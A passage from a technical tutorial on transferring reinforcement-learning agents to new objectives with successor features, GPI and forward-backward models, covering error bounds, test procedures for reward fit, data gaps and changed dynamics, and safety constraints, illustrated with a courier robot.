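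The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute value over all states and actions. The proof replaces r with the fitted reward φᵀw. This changes the best attainable return by at most the largest fitting error divided by 1 − γ, and the return of the agent's own policy by no more than that. The earlier argument bounds the loss under the fitted reward, and adding the limits on the two changes gives the full bound.

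A poor reward fit can cause the full loss, because GPI cannot correct for differences in reward that the fitted reward leaves out. If two actions earn 0.1 and −0.1 but the fitted reward gives both 0, the agent may take the worse one at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return would then be 20 lower than if it always took the better one.

The limit is lower when the error cannot recur at every step, which is often the case. Suppose the overseer wants to give 12 points for a delivery before noon and 10 for a later one. A parcel weight of 11 is wrong by 1 point at each delivery. With γ at 0.9, the general limit is 20 points. But the courier's trip ends with a delivery, so the error occurs only once and the courier can lose at most 2 points from the poor fit.

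Least-squares regression minimises the average squared error, but the bound depends on the largest error. In the earlier example, where a learned feature only partly separated the yard from the road, the fitted penalty was 3.05 instead of 5, an error of 1.95. The robot crossed the yard and scored 4 under the overseer's true reward, when taking the road would have scored 8.1. The loss was 4.1 points, compared with a bound of 39.

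### How the multiplier grows

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). No policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is smaller than this.

| γ | Range of values | Multiplier, 2/(1 − γ) | Most that a reward error of 0.1 can cost | Most that a value error of 1 can cost | That value error as a share of the largest value |
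|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 to 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.99 | −100 to 100 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 1% |
| 0.999 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.1% |

For any γ, a reward error of 0.1 at every step can reduce performance by at most a tenth of the range, while a value error of 1 makes the bound uninformative. When γ is 0.99, an error of 1 is 1 per cent of the largest value, so an agent whose value estimates are only that accurate has no guarantee. To guarantee a loss of no more than 20, its estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.1, or 0.1 per cent of the largest value.

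Reward errors and value errors behave differently because a reward error affects one step, whereas a value is a sum of future rewards. A wrong value can also make the agent repeat a mistake at every decision. A long horizon therefore makes the guarantee much harder to obtain, even if the network's relative accuracy stays the same.

### Three sources of loss

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss of a retargeted agent into inference, reward and approximation error. For GPI with successor features, the full bound is

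$$\|Q^*-Q^\pi\|_\infty\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\phi_{\max}\min_i\|w-w_i\|}_{\text{inference}}+\underbrace{\|r-\phi^\top w\|_\infty}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\|w\|\max_i\|\psi^{\pi_i}-\tilde\psi_i\|_\infty}_{\text{approximation}}\Big)$$

Here ψ̃ᵢ is the network's estimate of the successor features of policy i. More base policies reduce the inference error, better features reduce the reward error, and more data or training reduces the approximation error.

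Di Ventura and colleagues omit the factor 2/(1 − γ) from the approximation term, as do Borsa and colleagues. The factor is necessary because without it the limit in the one-state example would be 1, although the agent can lose 200. The factor appears in the original theorem by Barreto and colleagues, which Borsa and colleagues cite as their proof.

A universal successor feature network takes w as an input, so it has no inference error. With the factor restored, its bound is

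$$\|Q^*-Q^\pi\|_\infty\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r-\phi^\top w\|_\infty+\|w\|\,\|\psi^{\pi_w}-\tilde\psi(\cdot,w)\|_\infty\Big)$$

where π_w is the optimal policy for w. The network has to be accurate for weights on which it may never have trained.

For a forward-backward model, the relevant error is in the predicted visits to each state. If π is the policy that the model selects for task vector z, then

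$$\|Q^*-Q^\pi\|_\infty\le\frac{3\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)-F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\rho(s')\right|$$

With γ at 0.99, the expected discounted visits add up to 100. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, errors that add up to two-thirds of a visit are enough to make the bound uninformative. Di Ventura and colleagues split the error into inference error, which comes from vectors too short to represent the visits, and error from imperfect training. Their model has no separate reward error because it does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of given features. Sun and colleagues give a similar bound for learned successor features, with a multiplier of 3‖z‖/(1 − γ).

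In Di Ventura and colleagues' four-room grid, which had 104 states, the reward error of both successor-feature methods fell to zero as the number of features grew. But GPI's inference error rose, because the same number of policies had to cover a larger space of objectives, and the universal network's approximation error rose too. Adding features without adding policies or training can therefore move the loss from one term to another. The forward-backward model's inference error fell as its vectors grew longer, but it remained the model's largest error.

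All these bounds assume that the environment stays the same. *Robust Successor Features* extends the distance bound to environments whose dynamics have changed, such as a site where a gate now sticks. The extra terms depend on how far the probabilities of the next state have shifted, and they are zero if the dynamics haven't changed. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) bounds the value error with high probability, using the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

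### Why testers cannot measure the worst case

On a grid with 104 states, a program can solve for every value exactly and find the largest error. But a robot with a camera can receive more images than anyone could test, and estimating the policy's true value in each tested state would require running the policy many times.

The bounds depend on the largest error in any state, which random sampling can miss. Suppose a tester checks 3,000 random states and finds no error above 1. The tester can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of states have an error above 1, but the largest error could be in one of those states.

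Those states matter more after retargeting because the agent may visit places that are rare in the training data, where its predictions are likely to be worse. GPI also chooses the highest of many estimates, so it tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates. For a neural network, ε is therefore an assumption, and the theorems' guarantees depend on it.

### What average errors can establish

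Ollivier's formula for an agent that stays close to a reference policy uses average errors, which testers can estimate from data. Compared with an agent that has perfect estimates, such an agent loses approximately

$$\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\,\|\hat A-A\|^2$$

As before, A and Â are the true and estimated advantages, and T sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The approximation leaves out terms of order 1/T².

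Because advantages compare actions within a state, an error that raises the value of every action in a state by 50 has no effect, but the worst-case bounds count it as a value error of 50. The loss also grows with the square of the error, so halving the error quarters the loss.

In the earlier example, two actions earn 1 and −1 and the reference policy chooses them equally often, so their advantages are also 1 and −1. With γ at 0.99 and T at 10, perfect estimates improve the penalised return by about 5. If the agent estimates the advantages at 0.9 and −0.9, it loses about 0.05, or 1 per cent of that improvement, whereas the worst-case limit for a value error of 0.1 is 20. If it estimates both advantages at zero, it stays with the reference policy and forgoes the improvement of 5. The penalty stops it from always taking the worse action, which would lose 200.

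The penalty also limits what the overseer can achieve. With T at 10, even an agent with perfect estimates takes the better action only 55 per cent of the time, and its return before the penalty is about 10 out of a possible 100. A smaller T permits larger changes in behaviour but makes the formula less accurate, and Ollivier does not determine how small T can be.

An average can also hide a serious error in a rare situation. If one recorded step in 100,000 is at the yard gate, an advantage error of 10 there adds only 0.001 to the average squared error. An error of 0.1 on all the other steps adds ten times as much. An overseer who cares about the gate should therefore measure the error there separately.

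### From measurements to a claim

An overseer can combine these results into a procedure that relies on measured returns and uses the worst-case bounds only as a guide to what might go wrong.

1. **Set the scale.** Write down the weights, the discount factor, the starting states and the longest possible trip. Calculate the highest and lowest possible returns, and disregard any limit on the loss that is as large as the difference between them.

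2. **Check the reward.** Rate a fresh sample of steps that played no part in fitting the weights, including examples of everything the agent should avoid. Compare the ratings with φᵀw and record the average and largest errors for each kind of step. The overseer can then claim that the weights express the objective for the kinds of step in the sample.

3. **Limit the best possible return.** If the new weights are a mixture of training weights, combine the measured returns of the training policies as described above. The result is an upper limit on what any policy could earn from the same starting states, provided that the training policies are optimal for their own tasks. If the weights are not such a mixture, train a specialist agent for comparison. The best possible return may be higher than the specialist's, so this comparison can reveal a loss but cannot rule one out.

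4. **Check the predictions.** Run the base policies from fresh states, including states that the retargeted agent visits, and compare the predicted total of each feature with the actual one. For a universal or forward-backward model, check the policy that the new task vector selects. Test rewards and values separately, because a model can predict rewards well and values poorly, as Sun and colleagues found with camera images. These checks show where the predictions are reliable, but they do not establish ε.

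5. **Run the retargeted agent.** Use a simulator if a mistake could cause harm. If returns lie between −100 and 100, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 1,000 independent runs within 8.6 points of the true average, with 95 per cent confidence. With γ at 0.99, stopping each run after 500 steps changes its return by less than 0.7. If the upper limit from step 3 is 60 and the agent averages 50, the estimated loss is at most 10, plus a margin for the uncertainty in both figures.

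6. **Report the features separately.** With weights (10, −1, −5), a loss of 5 points could mean half a parcel or one entry into the yard. The return does not distinguish between them, so the overseer should also report the average number of entries and the largest number on any trip.

The overseer can then claim, with a stated confidence, that the agent's average return is within a stated distance of the best possible in the tested environment and from the tested starting states. To make such a claim about every state, the overseer would need either a system small enough for a program to calculate all its values or a proven limit on the network's errors.

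## Testing objectives, behaviours and conditions that training did not cover

Measured returns support claims only about the objectives and conditions under which they were measured, and an overseer will eventually need the robot to pursue other objectives or work in other conditions. If the courier robot then misbehaves, there are five possible causes. Its features may be unable to express the objective, or its base policies may lack the behaviour it requires. The robot may have reached states missing from its training data, the site may have changed, or the robot may be unable to observe something that matters. Each cause needs its own remedy, so adding a feature, for example, won't help a robot facing a locked gate.

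Comparing three returns helps to distinguish the causes: the return the agent predicts, the return it achieves under the fitted weights, and the return it achieves under the overseer's own ratings.

### Objectives that the features cannot express

Least-squares regression returns weights even for a reward outside the span of the features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that the guarantee of an optimal policy doesn't cover such rewards. Ollivier proves that when several rewards lead to the same task vector, the best policy for that vector is the optimal policy for their average, with no extra randomness to allow for uncertainty about which reward applies. The agent therefore pursues the nearest objective it can express as competently as it would pursue the right one, so its behaviour doesn't show that the guarantee has lapsed.

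Suppose the overseer decides that the courier robot may enter the yard at most twice a day. The overseer rates 10,000 recorded driving steps, giving 10 points per parcel, −1 per unit of energy and −20 for each entry after the day's second. The sample contains 500 deliveries and 100 entries, 5 of which broke the rule. The robot's features count entries but don't record their order within the day, so regression gives every entry the average penalty, 20 × 5/100 = 1 point.

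With weights of (10, −1, −1), the left turn scores 6.1 and the right turn 5.39, so the robot crosses the yard on every trip. On a day with ten trips it breaks the rule eight times and loses 160 points by the overseer's own ratings. The robot predicted 6.1 points per trip and achieves 6.1 under the fitted weights, so comparing those two numbers does not reveal the problem. The quality of the fit does not reveal it either, because the fitted weights explain 96 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The problem shows only when the overseer separates the errors by kind of step, which gives an error of 1 point on each permitted entry and 19 on each forbidden one.

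No other weight would make the robot follow the rule. With a penalty above 1.71, the robot never enters the yard. An overseer who can't wait for retraining should still prefer such a penalty, since the robot loses only 3.42 points a day by giving up the two permitted crossings. When no weights can express a rule, it is better to choose them by the consequences of each mistake than by least squares. A lasting fix requires adding a feature for entries after the second, including the day's count in the robot's state, and retraining.

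The loss is sometimes small, as it generally was when Barreto and colleagues trained their object-collecting agent on tasks that never distinguished the third type of object from the fourth. Those tasks gave the four types (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) points. The last task is the sum of the first two, so it adds nothing to the span. If a new task gives 1 point for the third type and none for the fourth, and the agent meets both equally often, the fit assigns half a point to each. The agent then wastes effort collecting the fourth type. If the fourth type is instead worth −1, both fitted values are zero, and the agent has no reason to seek the third type or avoid the fourth.

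Barreto and colleagues see the mild effect as consistent with their bound for rewards outside the span of the features, which loosens gradually as the fit gets worse. A courier can lose far more if the features don't distinguish a permitted entry from a forbidden one.

### Behaviours that no base policy contains

An objective can lie within the span and the agent may still fail to achieve it, as with the courier whose base policies all stood still, or in Hunt and colleagues' "tricky" tasks. The warning sign is a low return that the agent predicted correctly. Under the GPI guarantee, an agent with accurate values earns at least what it predicts, but that prediction may be low. The courier, for example, correctly predicts that it will earn nothing.

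A low return can also mean that the objective is difficult. To check, a tester can train a specialist for the objective, add it to the base policies and record how often GPI selects it. When Barreto and colleagues did this in the three-dimensional room, GPI came to rely on the specialist for tasks with negative points but not for tasks with only positive points. They recorded one run per task, so the contrast is informative but the exact selection rates mean little.

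This is the easiest of the five problems to repair, because the features and the old policies remain valid. The designer can keep the specialist as a new base policy if its successor features are accurate. Barreto and colleagues checked that the error in the successor features fell during training.

### States that the data leave out

During training, each value estimate moves towards a target that includes the estimated value of the next action the policy would choose. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, but the data may contain no example of that action. If the estimate is too high, no data corrects it, and the error spreads to the estimates for states that lead there. For example, if no recorded trip uses the alley behind the depot and the network overestimates its value by 3 points, the courier will learn to prefer routes towards the alley.

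In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) showed that forward-backward models in a maze predicted higher values as the training data became smaller or less varied, yet all the resulting policies earned low returns. A prediction well above the achieved return is therefore a warning sign, while a high prediction alone is not reassuring, since poor data can produce it. Some overestimates are obvious without a trial run. For example, the network is wrong if it predicts 1.3 deliveries when the courier is carrying one parcel.

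The researchers' remedy, which they call value-conservative training, adds a penalty to the usual training error. Apart from an entropy term, the penalty is

$$c\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top z\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top z\right]\right)$$

Here μ favours the actions with the highest estimated values, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of recorded ones, for many task vectors z at once. In one test, the researchers removed every leftward action from the maze data. The remaining data still held enough information to reach two goals, but the ordinary model reached neither, while the conservative model reached both.

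A second version, measure-conservative training, lowers the predicted number of future visits instead of the value. The table gives average scores on 17 tasks in four simulated environments.

| Training data | Ordinary model | Value-conservative | Measure-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps from each of three datasets | 99 | 148 | 136 |
| Full dataset, from an algorithm that seeks novelty | 389 | 390 | 396 |
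| Full dataset, from an algorithm that learns varied skills | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Full dataset, from random actions | 111 | 131 | 133 |

Conservative training keeps an agent away from what its data don't cover, but adds no information about it. It helped most when data were scarce and did no harm when they were plentiful. The way the data were collected mattered more than the training method. Data collected by seeking novelty gave scores about three times those from random actions.

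Company records usually come from machines that were operating with a single objective. On such datasets, the ordinary model failed every task and scored 10 per cent as much as a method trained for a single task, while the value-conservative model scored about 68 per cent as much.

For the courier, the choice between the two versions matters more than their scores indicate, because Jeen and colleagues derive the measure-conservative version on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If the overseer penalises yard entries, lowering the predicted visits makes an unfamiliar turn appear to avoid the yard. Value-conservative training lowers the value itself, so it is safer for objectives with penalties.

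### Changes in the environment

If the training data come from several environments and the agent can't tell them apart, a successor feature network blends them. Suppose the far gate of the yard was locked on half of the recorded days, and nothing in the robot's input shows which. Training draws single steps from all days, so the gate appears to open on half of all attempts. Under the weights (10, −1, 0), the value V of pushing at the gate satisfies

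$$V=-1+\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0.9\,V$$

This gives V = 7.27, so the left turn at the junction is worth 5.55 and the right turn 5.39, and the robot goes left every day. On a locked day it pushes at the gate indefinitely, because it treats each new attempt as having an even chance of opening it.

Errors in the Bellman equation are a warning sign. After each failed push, the robot has received −1 and expects 0.9 × 7.27 from then on, a total 1.73 below its prediction. On an open day, the delivery exceeds the prediction by the same amount. The errors cancel over many days, but on any one day they all have the same sign. An overseer can monitor them separately for each feature while the robot works, before changing the objective.

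Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found the same kind of interference in forward-backward models. They trained models on grids with doors in different places, then compared the actions a model chose in one state under many random task vectors. The model chose the same action for most vectors if it had trained on a single layout, but not if it had trained on a mixture of layouts. In two kinds of maze, the ordinary forward-backward model did no better than an agent that moved at random.

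Their remedy first gives the agent one recorded run of random exploration in the new environment, without rewards. A network summarises the run as a vector, which becomes an extra input to F. In the best version, Rotation-FB, training also draws task vectors from a separate region for each kind of environment. The researchers compared this with a model that received a label for each training environment. The table lists scores for environments seen in training, then for unseen ones.

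| Model | Mazes with new walls | Walking in new wind directions | Lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| With environment labels | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The labelled model performed best in familiar environments and worst in new ones, so excellent results at the training sites are no evidence that a model will work at a new site. Rotation-FB adapted much better but still lost more than a third of its score in new mazes. It also needs a run of about 100 exploratory steps, since shorter runs gave poor results. A courier that explores at random may drive into the yard, so someone should steer it during this run or limit where it can go. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration could fail in more complex environments.

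*Robust Successor Features* instead has the overseer describe the new dynamics directly. It writes the probability of each next state as a weighted sum, as successor features do with the reward, so it has one set of weights for the objective and another for the dynamics. The test used a grid of 3 by 4 squares where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained the agent on four combinations of slipping and step penalty, then tested it on 620 combinations within the same range.

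It chose the best action in 93.6 per cent of states, compared with 86.7 per cent for a universal successor feature network trained on the same four settings. Its average value error was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for the universal network. The universal network was most accurate when the chance of moving as intended was close to 0.8, the average of its two training values, which again suggests blending. The test supplied the correct weights for the dynamics, so these figures don't reflect how hard it is to notice a change and estimate its size.

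Some changes are much less harmful than a moved wall. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) trained forward-backward models on simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal mass and damping, then tested them at 1 and 2 times. At the normal values, the ordinary model matched one trained specifically for that setting on two of three bodies, and on the third, a four-legged robot, it scored 551 against 729. At double those values, it fell short on all three and scored 333 on the four-legged robot. A blend of the policies for a light and a heavy body can control a body in between, but a blend of the routes to two doors sends a robot into the wall between them. Testers should therefore report results inside and outside the training range separately, and treat a change of layout as outside it.

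### Things the agent cannot observe

Poor observations cause two different failures in a forward-backward model. They make the agent's estimates of its position and the results of its actions wrong if the forward network F receives them, and make the model represent the task incorrectly if the backward network B does. Suppose a robot takes two camera images that look identical, one inside the fence and one outside, and the overseer rates them −5 and 0. The model can only give both the average, −2.5.

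Jeen and colleagues measured the combined effect by replacing the agent's whole observation with zeros on a random fifth of the steps in one test, and by adding noise to every observation in another. They also tried a model with memory, in which recurrent networks summarise the last 32 observations and actions.

| Body | Blank steps: ordinary / with memory | Noise: ordinary / with memory | Full observation |
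|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 117 / 673 | 155 / 711 | 729 |
| Two-legged walker | 76 / 511 | 339 / 434 | 637 |
| Two-legged runner | 182 / 173 | 213 / 150 | 474 |

In five of the six cases, the ordinary model scored less than half as much as a model with full observation. Losing a fifth of the observations reduced the four-legged robot's score by 84 per cent, so an overseer can't assume that a small sensor fault will cause only a small loss. Memory restored most of the performance on two bodies but did not help on the runner.

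The model's input may be missing a relevant fact if the same input leads to different outcomes and predictions improve when the model also receives recent history. If predictions don't improve, the robot's sensors probably record no evidence of the missing fact, and the designer has to add a sensor that does. For example, a robot can use memory to recall that a gate was locked five minutes ago, but not to learn a nursery's opening hours.

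### A test procedure

The tests should start with the reward fit, because checking it requires no driving. The overseer lists the pairs of situations that the objective must distinguish, such as a second and a third entry, rates examples of each, and compares the fitting errors for each kind of step. An error is too large if it could reverse the choice between the best route and the next best. In the two-entry example, the routes differ by only 0.71 points under the fitted weights, but the fit is wrong by 19 points on a forbidden entry. The overseer should therefore reject these weights.

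Next, the agent runs in a simulator or a closed area, and the tester compares the three returns. The threshold should allow for chance. For 1,000 trips with returns between −10 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a threshold of 0.86 points. A larger shortfall from the prediction means the predictions are wrong. The tester should also check the agent's actions, because value errors alone can mislead. In the tests of *Robust Successor Features*, a version trained only on changing dynamics had the largest value errors of the four methods but the second-highest share of correct actions.

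Disagreement between models can show where their predictions are likely to be wrong. To measure it, the designer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and compares their predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports results for five copies of a model that predicts future observations. In situations close to the training data, disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual error. Under random behaviour, which was further from the data, the correlation was only 0.03. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better.

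Hidden changes are even harder to detect. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) points out that if models predict from a starting image and a list of planned actions, a change halfway through affects neither input, so their predictions do not change. Copies of a successor feature network could agree about a locked gate for the same reason. Strong disagreement is therefore a reason to stop, but agreement does not show that it is safe to proceed.

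The most direct test uses objectives that were not used in training. The designer should set these aside before training begins, including some between the training weights, some beyond them and some with reversed signs. If the agent passes on all 60 of 60 randomly drawn objectives, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on at most about 5 per cent of objectives drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to objectives that involve a new kind of rule. For a few of the objectives, the tester compares the agent with a specialist trained on that objective alone, which is the only way to detect a missing behaviour.

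| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Large fitting errors on one kind of step | The features cannot express the objective | Add a feature and train its successor features |
| The return matches the prediction, but a specialist earns much more | No base policy has the behaviour | Add the specialist to the base policies |
| The return is far below the prediction in rarely recorded states | Gaps in the data | Collect data there or use value-conservative training |
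| Prediction errors keep the same sign all day | The environment has changed | Give the agent the new conditions or retrain it |
| Predictions improve with recent history | Missing observations | Add memory or a sensor |

The overseer should decide before the tests which results will lead to retraining. For ordinary losses, the overseer can compare the total loss with the deliveries missed because of retraining. If the robot loses half a point per trip and the objective will apply for 2,000 trips, the total loss is 1,000 points, or 100 parcels, so retraining is worthwhile if it would mean fewer than 100 missed deliveries. A forbidden action needs a stricter threshold, because averaging it with successful deliveries hides it. One such action in testing should be enough to withdraw the new weights.

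The plan should allow time to train a new model, since Jeen found that fine-tuning a model pretrained on poor data was no better than training from scratch. Until the new model is ready, the robot can return to its old weights if the site and its sensors haven't changed. If they have, the tests under the old objective no longer apply either, and the robot should stop.

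## Keeping safety limits in force when the objective changes

Tests can show that the courier robot stays out of the yard under one set of weights, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave under the next set. Some rules should hold whatever the overseer asks for, and a weight on a feature cannot guarantee that.

### A penalty is a price

With a penalty of 5 points per yard entry, the robot enters the yard only if the shortcut gains more than 5 points. At 10 points per parcel, the shortcut gains 1.71 points before the penalty, so the robot takes the road. Suppose the site has to deliver urgent medicine one morning, and the overseer raises the parcel weight to 50. Turning left now scores 45 − 1.9 − 5 = 38.1 and turning right scores 40.5 − 2.71 = 37.79, so the robot crosses the yard. The overseer didn't change the penalty, but the higher parcel weight raised the gain from the shortcut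 to 5.31 points.

A penalty of 1,000 would keep the robot out in this case, but small errors in the predicted number of entries could then determine its route, as in the earlier example with a penalty of 50.

The alternative is to state the limit separately from the objective. A constrained Markov decision process is a task in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a budget b:

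$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le b$$

If c counts yard entries and b is 0, no parcel weight can justify an entry. If b is 0.1, the robot may enter on one trip in ten, because the budget applies to the average.

### How GPI can create harm

The GPI theorem's guarantee covers only the weighted total of the features, not each feature separately. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the agent causes harm that none of its base policies would have caused.

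Suppose an agent has two features, reward and harm, and the overseer has given harm a weight of 0. From the start state, action a leads to a second state, and action b ends the episode with no reward or harm. The second state has a safe exit with a reward of 1 and a harmful exit with a reward of 2. Policy 1 takes a and then the safe exit. Policy 2 takes b, but would take the harmful exit if it reached the second state. With γ at 0.9, the stored totals at the start state are as follows.

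| First action, and policy followed afterwards | Reward | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then policy 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| a, then policy 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| b, which ends the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPI chooses action a because its value is 1.8, and then takes the harmful exit. The theorem holds, since 1.8 is more than either base policy earns. But a tester who ran each base policy from the start state would never have seen any harm.

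Deleting policy 2 would not help. In the second state, GPI compares all the actions, and the harmful exit has a value of 2 whichever policy is followed afterwards. The agent would still take action a, because its value under policy 1 is 0.9, and then switch to the harmful exit because its reward is higher. A penalty of 1.5 on harm would prevent this, but only until the reward for the harmful exit rose above 2.5.

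An agent with a harm budget of zero could treat the 0.9 in the harm column of the stored totals as a warning and exclude every combination of action and policy with any predicted harm. It would then choose a at the start because of policy 1, and only the safe exit would remain in the second state. If the predictions are exact and the agent has a harmless option at the start, this rule never causes harm, because the policy that made one step acceptable is still available at the next.

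The rule doesn't extend easily to budgets above zero. An agent allowed 0.1 expected entries could use the whole allowance at one decision and again at the next, so it has to track what remains. Neural networks also rarely predict exactly zero, so the designer must choose a threshold and accept some errors.

### Letting the limit set the penalty

Most methods for constrained tasks turn the budget back into a penalty, but adjust the penalty until the agent keeps to the budget. The adjustable penalty λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, combined this idea with GPI, after noting that ordinary GPI does not guarantee that the new policy respects a constraint. The same successor features predict both reward and cost, with weights w_r for the first and w_c for the second. Written in terms of costs, the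 agent follows

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\left[\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w_r-\lambda\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w_c\right]$$

To find λ without training on the new task, the method starts with λ at zero and picks the base policy with the best score. It then raises λ if that policy's predicted cost is over the budget, lowers it if the cost is under, and picks again.

When the courier carries urgent medicine and has a budget of zero entries, the yard route initially scores 5.31 points higher than the road. Its predicted entry exceeds the budget, so λ rises until it passes 5.31. The road then scores higher, and λ stops changing. With the ordinary parcel weight, λ would have stopped just above 1.71. The overseer sets the permitted number of entries, and the method finds the penalty per entry needed to enforce it.

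A budget of 0.1 entries is harder to handle. Taking the road uses less than the budget, so λ falls again and hovers around 5.31, where the two routes tie. Crossing the yard on a random tenth of trips would make the best use of the budget, but an agent that always takes the highest score cannot do that, and may cross on any trip when λ dips. Feng and colleagues leave randomised policies with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

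Their theorem bounds how far the agent's score can fall below the best possible score. The bound grows with the distance between the new task and the nearest training task, in both reward and safety, and with errors in λ and the predicted values. But the score combines reward and safety, so an agent that earns enough reward could exceed the budget and still stay within the bound. The theorem also assumes that some policy meets the budget. Estimating λ also requires a mixture of the *base* policies that meets it, and a courier that has learned only yard routes has no such mixture.

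In simulations with traps, a reaching arm and a wheeled robot, Feng and colleagues' method generally led to fewer failures than ordinary successor features or the other methods they tested. In the four-room world, fixing the penalty λ at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. Updating the estimate less frequently increased failures, but they stayed well below those with a fixed penalty. No method eliminated failures during learning, when agents also have to explore.

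*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* also keeps separate weights for reward and cost, and adjusts λ after every episode. In its tests, the agent had to cross a grid to a goal while taking at most five steps on forbidden squares. By the end of training, it reached the goal within that limit in about 70 per cent of attempts in a one-room grid, where the best competing methods exceeded 80 per cent. Its success rate was over 60 per cent with two rooms and over 30 per cent with three, and no competitor matched it in either. The agent was still exploring heavily, and the researchers had tuned their own method but not most of the others. Even so, these success rates are too low to justify promising that the robot will stay out of the yard.

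The same agents coped better with a change in the location of the forbidden squares. After training around a diamond-shaped area, they adapted quickly to a larger square when the researchers updated only the weights. They even found a path when the researchers swapped nearly all the forbidden and permitted squares. Further training of the full model helped agents that had first trained their feature network on random observations from the whole grid. It sometimes made the other agents perform worse, probably because they had no good features for areas they had always avoided.

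An overseer may also want to change the limits. *CORMA* (2026) trains an agent on recorded data and guides it by its remaining budgets, which addresses the problem of an agent claiming its allowance again at every step. The tests used combinations of budgets absent from training. On three tasks, the agent met every limit, while every competing method broke at least one. One competing method often earned high returns at the expense of the limits. CORMA's highest cost on the three tasks was 97 to 99 per cent of the budget, so a slightly different environment could push it over.

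"Constrained GPI" is a misleading name in this context because the method constrains the agent's value estimates rather than its behaviour. In *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Kim worry that a universal successor feature network may make large errors for task weights far from those used in training, for example when an agent trained to approach a target has to avoid it. Their method calculates lower and upper limits on the true optimal value and keeps the network's estimate between them.

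The lower limit is the best value that any training policy achieves on the new task. The upper limit extends the calculation for mixtures of objectives to negative coefficients. For example, the objective with a yard penalty of 10 is twice the objective with a penalty of 5, minus the objective with no penalty. The best return with a penalty of 5 is 5.39, and no policy can score below −10 with no penalty, so the new value cannot exceed 2 × 5.39 + 10 = 20.78. The true value is 5.39, so the limit is loose, but it would rule out an estimate of 40. The method improved on GPI in an object-collecting game, with a reaching arm and in a three-dimensional world seen through a camera. Better estimates may prevent some accidents, but the method does not stop an agent from choosing a harmful action that increases its return.

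### Rare harm and certain harm

An average cost treats frequent small accidents and rare large ones alike. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, addressed this by also storing how much the feature totals vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those totals, the value of an action becomes approximately

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w+\frac{\beta}{2}\,w^\top\Sigma^\pi(s,a)\,w$$

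A negative β makes the agent avoid variable returns. Of the two robots from an earlier section, one enters the yard once on a random tenth of trips, and the other enters ten times on one trip in a hundred. Both average 0.1 entries per trip, so both lose an average of 0.5 points at a penalty of 5 per entry. With β at −0.1, the first robot's loss counts as 0.61 and the second's as 1.74. The overseer can now express a preference between them and still change the weights without retraining.

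Gimelfarb and colleagues proved that the GPI guarantee also holds for an exact version of this risk-adjusted value. Having cautious base policies is not enough, because the agent must also use this value to compare them. In a small grid with two kinds of trap, both base policies were optimal for a risk-averse agent on their own tasks. On a new task, the agent missed the best cautious route when it compared the policies by average return, but found it by combining parts of both policies when it took risk into account.

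Over 128 tasks in a four-room world with traps, the risk-aware agent's failures gradually declined, while an agent using ordinary successor features failed slightly more often over time. The risk-aware agent collected less reward because it gave up objects near the traps. With a simulated arm trained on four targets, it also failed considerably less often on eight new ones, even though most of the dangerous areas surrounded targets it had never trained on. To keep the arm's calculations manageable, the researchers assumed that the features vary independently.

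Variance is an imperfect measure of danger. Feng and colleagues added objects that paid a reward only 5 per cent of the time, and the risk-aware agent left them alone, although an uncertain gain does no harm. Missing a real danger matters more for the courier. If the robot crosses the yard on every trip, the number of entries doesn't vary, so β adds nothing to the penalty. Risk-aware transfer suits hazards that occur only sometimes, and it needs a separate limit for harm that the agent can cause reliably.

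### Safety controllers outside the objective

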